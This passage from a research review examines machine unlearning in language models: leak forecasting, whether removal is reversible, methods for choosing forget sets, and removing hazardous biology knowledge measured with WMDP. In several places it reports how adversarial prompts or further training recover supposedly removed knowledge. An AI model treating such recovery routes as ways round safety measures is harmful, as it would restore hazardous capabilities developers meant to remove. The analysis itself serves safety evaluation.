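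BLUR suggests a simpler explanation that needs no graph. Forgotten names may disrupt a model's output, in which case prompts with more of those names will get worse answers, however the facts are linked. Hu and colleagues asked unlearned models a harmless question together with one from the forget set. After gradient ascent on the Harry Potter material, the score on the harmless question was 0.31 alone and 0.14 in combination. Part of the drop may come from having to answer two questions, since they don't report the original model's score on the combination.

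The way Shah and colleagues scored responses adds further doubt. They instructed language model judges to estimate what percentage of a response was factual, unverifiable or fabricated. The published instructions contain neither the question nor the correct answer, so a response could score well by making true statements that don't answer the question.

### Rewriting the prompts

Shah and colleagues tested whether the relationship is causal by rewriting prompts to change their scores. For each subject, they added names to 100 low-scoring prompts and removed names from 100 high-scoring ones.

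| Change to the prompt | Method | Factual recall before | Factual recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names added | WHP | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Names added | GA+KL | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Names removed | WHP | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Names removed | GA+KL | 0.37 | 0.62 |

All four changes went in the direction the correlations predict. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that unlearning acts on the structure of the knowledge. But at least one rewritten prompt changed more than the score, because it supplied details that the model would otherwise have had to produce itself. The original prompt said that Ted Kennedy had voted against a bill because of its cost. The new version identified the bill as the 2003 Medicare act and listed three other senators who voted against it with him. Checking that the two versions have similar embeddings can't rule out such additions.

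The starting values also conflict with the sign reversal. Under GA+KL, recall before any rewriting was 0.37 for the high-scoring prompts, which have more links, and 0.13 for the low-scoring ones. A negative correlation should produce the opposite order.

A comparison of prompt styles supports the same conclusion. Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average scores, and under GA+KL they also produced more factual recall than plain questions for every model and both subjects, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The negative relationship therefore appears among prompts of the same style but not between these two styles. The experiment shows that adding or removing names can have opposite effects under the two methods, but it gives much weaker evidence that links between facts are the reason.

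### Forecasting leaks

Shah and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a prompt would produce a factual response. The best, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.834 on held-out prompts. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen prompt that produced a factual response above a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The forecast used the unlearning method, model size, subject and prompt style as well as the graph measures. It also covered the original models, which recall far more than the unlearned ones. Some of that AUC would have come from telling the original models apart from the unlearned ones, which does not help a developer decide which of two facts is more likely to leak from the same unlearned model.

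Each of the four graph measures in the forecast had an AUC of about 0.51 when used alone. The measures may still be useful for a single method, because their opposite signs under WHP and GA+KL partly cancel when the data are pooled. But the forecast depends on knowing the method. Logistic regression, a simpler model, had an AUC of 0.799 on held-out prompts about familiar subjects. Its AUC was 0.69 when Shah and colleagues trained it on Harry Potter and tested it on senators, and 0.65 in the other direction.

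### Suppressed or erased?

Another approach is to examine how much unlearning changed the model and test whether the change lasts. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) call forgetting reversible if brief further training restores performance on the forget set. They call it catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. The ideal is irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, which permanently removes only the target knowledge.

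Their summary measure, the mean PCA distance, compares the original and unlearned models on the same texts, so it measures drift between two versions of a model rather than overlap between two sets of data. At each layer, they find the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most, then measure how far the average activation has moved along each. If it moved by 3 and 4, the distance at that layer is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. The final figure is the average over all layers.

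Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to carry out 100 removal requests on Yi-6B, a language model, then trained it on the removed data. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate in unlearning | Drift before relearning | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Forget accuracy, relearned | Retain accuracy, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 9.6 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
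| Middle | 11.5 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Highest | 133.2 | 0.05% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

Forget accuracy was very low after unlearning in all three cases, so accuracy alone could not predict which models would recover. Drift was a better indicator because the model with the highest drift did not recover, while the other two returned to their original performance.

That is a useful warning against treating low accuracy as proof of deletion. But the model that failed to recover had also lost nearly all the abilities it was meant to keep, so the drift reflected severe damage to the whole model rather than the clean removal of particular knowledge. Recovery in the other two models is also hard to interpret, because the further training used the forget set itself and a model that had never seen those texts might have learned them just as quickly.

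Xu and colleagues came closer to the ideal by combining WAGLE, which restricts updates to influential weights, with a form of GradDiff. Forget accuracy fell to 37.8% and retain accuracy to 55.9%. Further training on retain data raised forget accuracy only to 46.9%. In a stronger run, forget accuracy was 27.8% after unlearning and 31.5% after training on unrelated data. They describe the forgetting as seemingly irreversible and non-catastrophic, although retain accuracy fell by 10 and 14 points in the two runs.

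Drift on forget texts was 11.8 in the first WAGLE run, almost the same as in the gradient ascent run that recovered completely. But one model was later trained on the forget set and the other only on retain data, and Xu and colleagues found that training on the forget set restored performance fastest. No single level of drift can therefore distinguish suppression from erasure, and Xu and colleagues limit their claim about prediction to comparisons with the same kind and amount of further training.

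### Forget–retain overlap has no direct test

None of these four studies measures forget–retain overlap in the original model and then tests whether it predicts relearning. The TOFU experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* comes closest, because its syntactically similar questions come from the retain set and their wording could have been compared with the forget questions before unlearning. However, the experiment uses only one forget set and compares two kinds of data for training after unlearning. It can therefore suggest which retained examples are likely to bring back a forgotten fact, but not which forget sets are most prone to relearning.

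Cheng and colleagues' fish experiment provides similar, tentative evidence. When they retrained the model on pictures it recognized less well after unlearning, it also recognized some of the forgotten pictures again. But all the fish had the same label, so that may explain the recovery rather than shared structure.

A direct test would need many forget sets with different amounts of overlap. Researchers would measure the overlap in the original model, unlearn every set to the same degree, and give all the unlearned models the same further training. The equal degree of forgetting matters because a set that overlaps heavily with retained data may be harder to unlearn, and it would then seem to return easily because much of it was never removed.

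Researchers would also have to retrain a reference model without each forget set, then give it the same further training as the unlearned model. Only recovery beyond the reference's would count as the return of removed knowledge, because when overlap is high, a model can answer forget questions by generalising from the retain data, much as the retrained classifier recognised many of the deleted couches. TOFU is small enough to make this retraining practical. The 100 Wikipedia forget sets that Su and colleagues used would provide more variety, but without retrained references, researchers could show only that overlap predicts recovery, not that the recovered knowledge had survived unlearning.

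## Can the measures guide the choice of what to remove?

Before unlearning, a developer has to decide which examples to put in the forget set, whether to split or refuse a removal request, and which retain data to protect. Overlap with the retain data could inform all of these decisions, but researchers have mainly used it to decide what to protect. They have chosen or split forget sets using other properties, such as the variance within the set and how strongly the model memorised each example.

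### Leaving outliers out of the forget set

*UPCORE* finds that more varied forget sets do more damage. Its method therefore lowers the variance by dropping the most unusual examples from the forget set, and unlearns only the rest.

1. Run each forget question through the original model and record the penultimate layer's activations at the last token.
2. Build an isolation forest, a collection of trees that split the examples at random values of random features until each example is alone.
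3. Remove the 10% of examples that the trees isolate most quickly.
4. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the remaining 90%.

An example that takes $h$ splits on average to isolate gets an outlier score of $2^{-h/c(n)}$, where $c(n)$ is the average number of splits for a set of $n$ examples. For 400 examples, roughly the size of the forget sets in the tests, $c(n)$ is about 11.1. An example that takes 6 splits scores 0.69, and one that takes 12 scores 0.47.

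The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with six topics from CounterFact, a set of short factual statements for a model to complete. They compared it with unlearning the whole forget set and with leaving out a random 10% of that set. For each approach, they plotted the trade-off between forgetting and each of five measures of retention, then calculated the area under each curve. Pruning outliers gave the largest area in all 15 comparisons across gradient ascent, NPO and training the model to refuse. With gradient ascent, for example, the area for retention of neighbouring facts was 0.608, compared with 0.568 for the whole set and 0.558 for random pruning. The gains on TriviaQA were smaller.

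The table shows scores after ten epochs of gradient ascent. All columns except the last measure how much of the correct answer the model's answer contains.

| Examples unlearned | Forget set | Retain set | Neighbouring facts | Real authors | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.997 | 0.546 | 0.820 | 1.000 | 0.433 |
| All | 0.018 | 0.381 | 0.144 | 0.669 | 0.182 |
| Random 90% | 0.011 | 0.411 | 0.104 | 0.724 | 0.211 |
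| 90% without outliers | 0.017 | 0.430 | 0.190 | 0.706 | 0.350 |

Pruning outliers preserved much more model utility, but it hardly protected the facts closest to the forget set, where the score still fell by more than three quarters.

The model also mostly forgot the pruned facts. Their score fell from 1.00 to 0.053 with gradient ascent, 0.127 with refusal training and 0.231 with NPO. Scores for randomly pruned facts fell to similar levels (0.022, 0.169 and 0.206), so the way the method chooses what to prune has little to do with this. Forgetting spreads through a whole topic, which also damages the neighbouring facts.

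Each answer is a single token, so a score of 0.053 means the model still completes about one pruned fact in 19. If the figures come from the same checkpoint and the forget score covers the whole set, the score for the other 90% is about 0.013. In that case, the model is about four times as likely to complete a pruned outlier as one of the other facts. This difference hardly matters for trivia, but it could be serious if the most dangerous item in the set were an outlier.

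An isolation forest does not use the retain data. Suppose the retained examples are at 0, nine forget examples are at 1 and one is at 10. The isolation forest will prune the example at 10, which is the furthest from the retained data, and keep the nine at 1. Pruning by overlap would remove those nine and keep the one at 10.

It is also uncertain whether lower variance explains the gains. Pruning with two other outlier detectors gave areas of 0.553 and 0.552 for neighbouring facts, slightly worse than no pruning. Across forget sets, variance had a correlation of −0.714 with model utility, but the researchers measured variance at the penultimate layer, while the unlearning changed weights only at layer 7. They also tested one measure of overlap, the gradient similarity between the forget data and MMLU. Its correlation with the drop in MMLU was −0.020, so it did not predict the drop here.

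### Searching for the hardest forget sets

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, had earlier searched for the forget sets that are hardest to unlearn. They gave every training image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and looked for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta_u(w); z_i) + \gamma\|w\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on image $z_i$ and $\theta_u(w)$ is the model after unlearning the images in proportion to their weights. The second term, with its small constant $\gamma$, keeps the search stable. The search alternates between two steps. It unlearns a model with the current weights, then shifts weight towards the images on which that model still has a low loss. After about 20 rounds, the images with the largest weights form the worst-case forget set.

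When the forget sets each held a tenth of CIFAR-10, models retrained without them misclassified 5.3% of a random set but none of the worst-case set. The search had therefore found images that a model can classify correctly without training on them. Fan and colleagues suggest that these images are strongly correlated with the retained ones. They support this by showing that a model trained without the worst-case set does about as well as models trained on subsets chosen by dedicated selection methods. They didn't measure overlap in the model's representations or gradients.

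The "worst-case" images are the ones that are hardest to remove, not the ones whose removal does the most collateral damage. Of nine approximate methods, only two had much lower retain accuracy, by 16 to 17 points, when they unlearned the worst-case images instead of random ones. Both are relabelling methods that move the boundaries between classes. For the other seven, retain accuracy was either higher or less than one point lower.

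The images with the smallest weights are the easiest to unlearn. But each round of the search involves ten epochs of training, so choosing a forget set this way takes a lot of computation.

For a deletion request, the model's answer on a worst-case image doesn't need to change, because a reference model retrained without the forget data would classify the image the same way. If the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, the hardest items to remove are those the model can work out from the remaining data.

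### Splitting or refusing a request

Zhao and colleagues split mixed requests using the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm (RUM). It divides the forget set into groups of similar examples, then unlearns one group at a time, with a method chosen for each. Each group stays in the retain set until its turn. In the tests, RUM unlearned images with low memorisation first, then medium, then high. Splitting by memorisation raised SalUn's tug-of-war score and also helped three other methods, as the table shows.

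| Dataset | Method | All at once | Three random groups | Three groups by memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-10 | L1-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 | NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning | 0.734 | 0.589 | 0.784 |
| CIFAR-100 | L1-sparse | 0.824 | 0.604 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | NegGrad+ | 0.861 | 0.613 | 0.921 |

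Splitting at random made the results worse in every row, so a developer shouldn't split a request without a good reason for the grouping. The test also favoured the procedure because Zhao and colleagues built its forget sets from three clearly separated levels of memorisation, whereas a real request may contain mostly images of one kind.

Some of the gain comes from later steps repairing damage done by earlier ones. SalUn makes the model forget too much when it unlearns the least memorised images, and training for the next groups restores some of what was lost. Running a method three times can also take more computation. Fine-tuning goes through the whole retain set at least once per group, so using three groups roughly triples the computation. Skipping the least memorised group saves some of it.

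Zhao and colleagues leave splitting the forget set by overlap to future work. Their entanglement score describes a whole set, so it can't assign single examples to groups. A developer could instead use each example's similarity to its nearest retained neighbour, but an experiment would have to show that the groups need different treatment, as one did for memorisation.

Zhao and colleagues say that for some requests every approximate method may be inadequate, and that the developer should then retrain the model instead. Nobody seems to have established the level of overlap at which approximate methods become inadequate. Forecasts such as those of the *PREUNLEARN* auditor, which may put only about 70% of pairs in the right order, are better suited to choosing requests for a trial run than to refusing them. Retraining a large language model is rarely an option, so refusing a request usually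 means keeping the knowledge in the model and controlling access to it some other way.

### Protecting the nearest retained data

*What Should LLMs Forget* lets the developer choose the forget set, then narrows the target to particular words within it. For example, in the sentence "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the word *Carrie* contains the fact to be removed. The paper calls the link between a question and such a word a knowledge association, which it defines as the model's predicted probabilities at the point where the answer begins.

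The method, KARU, first uses a program that recognises names to list the answer words in the forget set, then trains the model by reinforcement learning. When the model answers a forget question, each listed word earns a reward of −1, each word of a refusal earns +1, and other words earn nothing. The signs are reversed for retained questions. A further term spreads out the model's predictions wherever the model produces a listed word, to keep it from becoming confident in a different answer. The training weakens the model's associations with the listed words, but it doesn't identify which associations are harmful.

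To protect retained knowledge, KARU relies on the link between proximity and damage in the paper's plot. It measures proximity with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h_x - \mu_F)^\top \Sigma_F^{-1} (h_x - \mu_F)},$$

where $h_x$ is the example's representation, and $\mu_F$ and $\Sigma_F$ are the mean and covariance of the forget set's representations. The distance counts less along directions in which the forget set itself varies a lot. If the forget set has a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, a retained example 10 units from the mean is at distance 1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

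Adaptive neighbourhood sampling then ranks the retained examples from nearest to farthest and draws each one with a probability proportional to

$$w(x) = 1 + \beta \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}(x)}{\alpha |R|}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the retain set that gets extra weight, and $\beta$ sets how much. With 1,000 retained examples, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 3$, the nearest example has a weight of 3.97, the 50th has 2.5, and everything from the 100th onwards has 1. The nearest 100 examples then make up about 22% of the draws instead of 10%.

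The researchers tested the sampling on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with RWKU and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The attack score, one of the three parts of the forget score, measures how much forgotten knowledge adversarial prompts recover. Lower is better for both scores.

| Algorithm | Retain sampling | Forget score | Attack score | Neighbouring knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
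| PPO | uniform | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| PPO | nearest favoured | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| GRPO | uniform | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| GRPO | nearest favoured | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

Favouring the nearest examples raised scores on neighbouring knowledge by about 6 points and hardly changed the overall forget score. This is some of the better evidence that proximity can guide protection, because the comparison was with uniform sampling from the same retain set rather than with no protection. However, with both algorithms, adversarial prompts recovered more of the forgotten knowledge than they did after uniform sampling. Training on close neighbours may therefore preserve ways to recover the target knowledge, although the paper reports no repeat runs to show how much these scores vary by chance.

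The researchers chose the Mahalanobis distance because it separated forget examples from retained ones better than the Euclidean and cosine distances. That doesn't show that it best predicts which retained examples unlearning will damage.

On part of RWKU, the distances changed by an average of 1.1% during training, and their ranking stayed almost the same (a Spearman correlation of 0.998 across steps). A developer using this method can therefore measure proximity once, at the start. This result may not carry over to gradient ascent, which can push a model much further from its starting point.

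### A narrow and a broad forget set for dangerous biology

Suppose a developer wants to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon and is choosing between two forget sets. The narrow one contains short sentences, each stating one dangerous fact. Sondej and Yang built such a set from WMDP, with three simple sentences for each of 144 biology questions, 432 in total. The broad one is a hypothetical collection of 400 research papers on dangerous pathogens.

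If each paper has 5,000 tokens and 1% of them describe something dangerous, the broad set has two million tokens, of which 20,000 are dangerous. Gradient ascent on the full text would use 99% ordinary biology. Most overlap measures would correctly rate this set as close to benign biology, but mainly because most of it is benign biology. It would be sensible to cut the papers down to the dangerous passages rather than give up on removing the topic.

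| Measure | What it could tell the developer | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance from a separate encoder | how close each set's topics are to general biology | whether this model has learned the material |
| Nearest neighbours | which benign passages are most like each dangerous fact | neighbours missing from the retain sample |
| Variance within the forget set | whether the set covers many unrelated facts | how close those facts are to benign biology |
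| Gradient alignment or leverage | which benign passages the first updates are likely to harm | the damage at the end of a long run |
| Frequency in training data | which facts are likely to resist removal | which benign facts will suffer |

The narrow set might also look safer than it is. Its short, simple sentences differ in form from textbook prose, so an encoder could place the two far apart even when they concern the same virus. Gradients could instead overstate the overlap, since sentences with the same grammar can have similar gradients whatever they are about. For example, by Sondej and Yang's measure, which compares the weight updates for two facts, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

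None of these measures shows how dangerous a fact is. Only an expert can judge that, and whoever decides what to remove has to consider that judgement separately.

### How unlearning WMDP affects nearby biology

No published score appears to measure how much WMDP material overlaps with benign biology or security text in a model before unlearning. The WMDP gradient cosines in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* don't compare dangerous material with the benign subjects closest to it.

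The closest evidence for biology comes from Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*. They used a language model to assign a topic to each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, they retrieved about 1,000 related Wikipedia articles and generated five multiple-choice questions per article. They then tested eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and sorted the results by the cosine similarity between each article's embedding and the topic's, both computed with a separate encoder.

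Accuracy fell most on articles close to the unlearned topics, and for nearly all the methods it recovered as distance increased. The eight methods include RMU, so the pattern also holds for a method that acts on activations and for a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. GradDiff and TAR, which is designed to resist tampering, reduced accuracy steeply at every distance. Earlier tests of the same models on MMLU had shown only small losses.

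Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on three other families of models and got nearly identical curves. They conclude that the spread of damage depends more on the method than on the model. A developer might therefore be able to measure a method's curve on one model and use it to decide which subjects to protect in another. But every model had unlearned the same WMDP biology, so the curves can't show whether a narrower or broader forget set would have done less damage.

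The distance measure has its own problems. The nearest articles to the 2001 anthrax attacks include one on anthrax weaponisation, which a developer may also want the model to forget, so some of the loss near the target may be intended. The seven nearest articles to Agent Orange include ones on an album of that name, a food dye and the colour orange. An encoder that makes such mistakes would lead a developer to protect the wrong text.

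Rinberg and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much more on the WMDP questions than on questions about the closest articles. They suspect that the methods suppress particular wording and leave the underlying concepts intact. If so, a narrow forget set could produce a low WMDP score while the model keeps much of the dangerous knowledge. But the questions about the closest articles cover other facts, many of them harmless, so the developer may want accuracy on them to fall less.

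### Would avoiding overlap leave the danger in place?

The main objection to choosing forget sets by overlap is that the most dangerous knowledge may also be the most entangled with knowledge the model should retain. Suppose an expert rates the danger of four facts as 9, 3, 2 and 1, and removing them would cause damage of 6, 1, 1 and 1, respectively. A developer who can accept total damage of 3 will remove the three less dangerous facts and leave the most dangerous one in the model.

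Removing only the clearly dangerous facts may not be enough either. Rinberg and colleagues cite Barez and co-authors' observation that a model can rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless pieces of knowledge. Removing the capability completely would require removing those pieces too, and they overlap with ordinary science.

One reply is that overlap should count as a drawback of removal but not decide what to remove. The developer would choose the forget set by how dangerous the knowledge is, then use the measurements to choose which retained data to protect and, in the linear theory, to set the strength of unlearning from leverage. This avoids leaving a fact out of the forget set merely because it is entangled with retained data, but the damage still has to be acceptable. The KARU results also suggest that protecting close neighbours can make the removed knowledge easier to recover.

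*UPCORE* gives a different answer, since the model mostly forgot the examples that the method left out. But this depends on forgetting spreading through a topic, which also damages neighbouring knowledge. A more precise unlearning method would do less damage but be more likely to leave the omitted facts in place.

Sondej and Yang propose keeping entangled facts in the forget set and changing the update instead. Their method, CIR, removes the directions that many texts share, so the rest of the update should be specific to the dangerous fact. In their example about capital cities, they first tried a simpler version that blocks whole rows and columns of the weight update. It cut the harm to the fact about Spain from 33% to 5% of the intended effect on a paraphrase of the fact about France. A filter that blocked individual weights was less accurate.

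In tests on WMDP biology and security questions, CIR training stopped once loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, while the competing methods were allowed a rise of 3%. CIR still reduced accuracy on the questions far more, even after further training on other hazardous facts. This is the strongest evidence that a developer doesn't have to choose between removing entangled knowledge and preserving general ability. But general Wikipedia text contains little virology, so a 0.1% rise could hide much larger losses in the benign biology closest to the target. Testing CIR on the RippleBench questions would show whether those losses occur.

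A developer who controls the original training could also reduce the conflict in advance, as Wybitul and colleagues did by training models that kept biology more separate from other subjects. In an existing model, removing any one step of a dangerous five-step procedure could stop a user who relies on the model alone, and overlap measures could help find the step whose removal would do the least damage to the model's other knowledge. This works only if the user can't find the missing step elsewhere and the model can't reconstruct it from the knowledge that remains.

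These replies all depend on the dangerous knowledge being at least partly distinct from the useful knowledge, and sometimes it isn't. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may both need to know how a virus evades the immune system, and no choice of forget set can remove that fact for one and keep it for the other. The developer then has to decide who should have access to a model that retains it.
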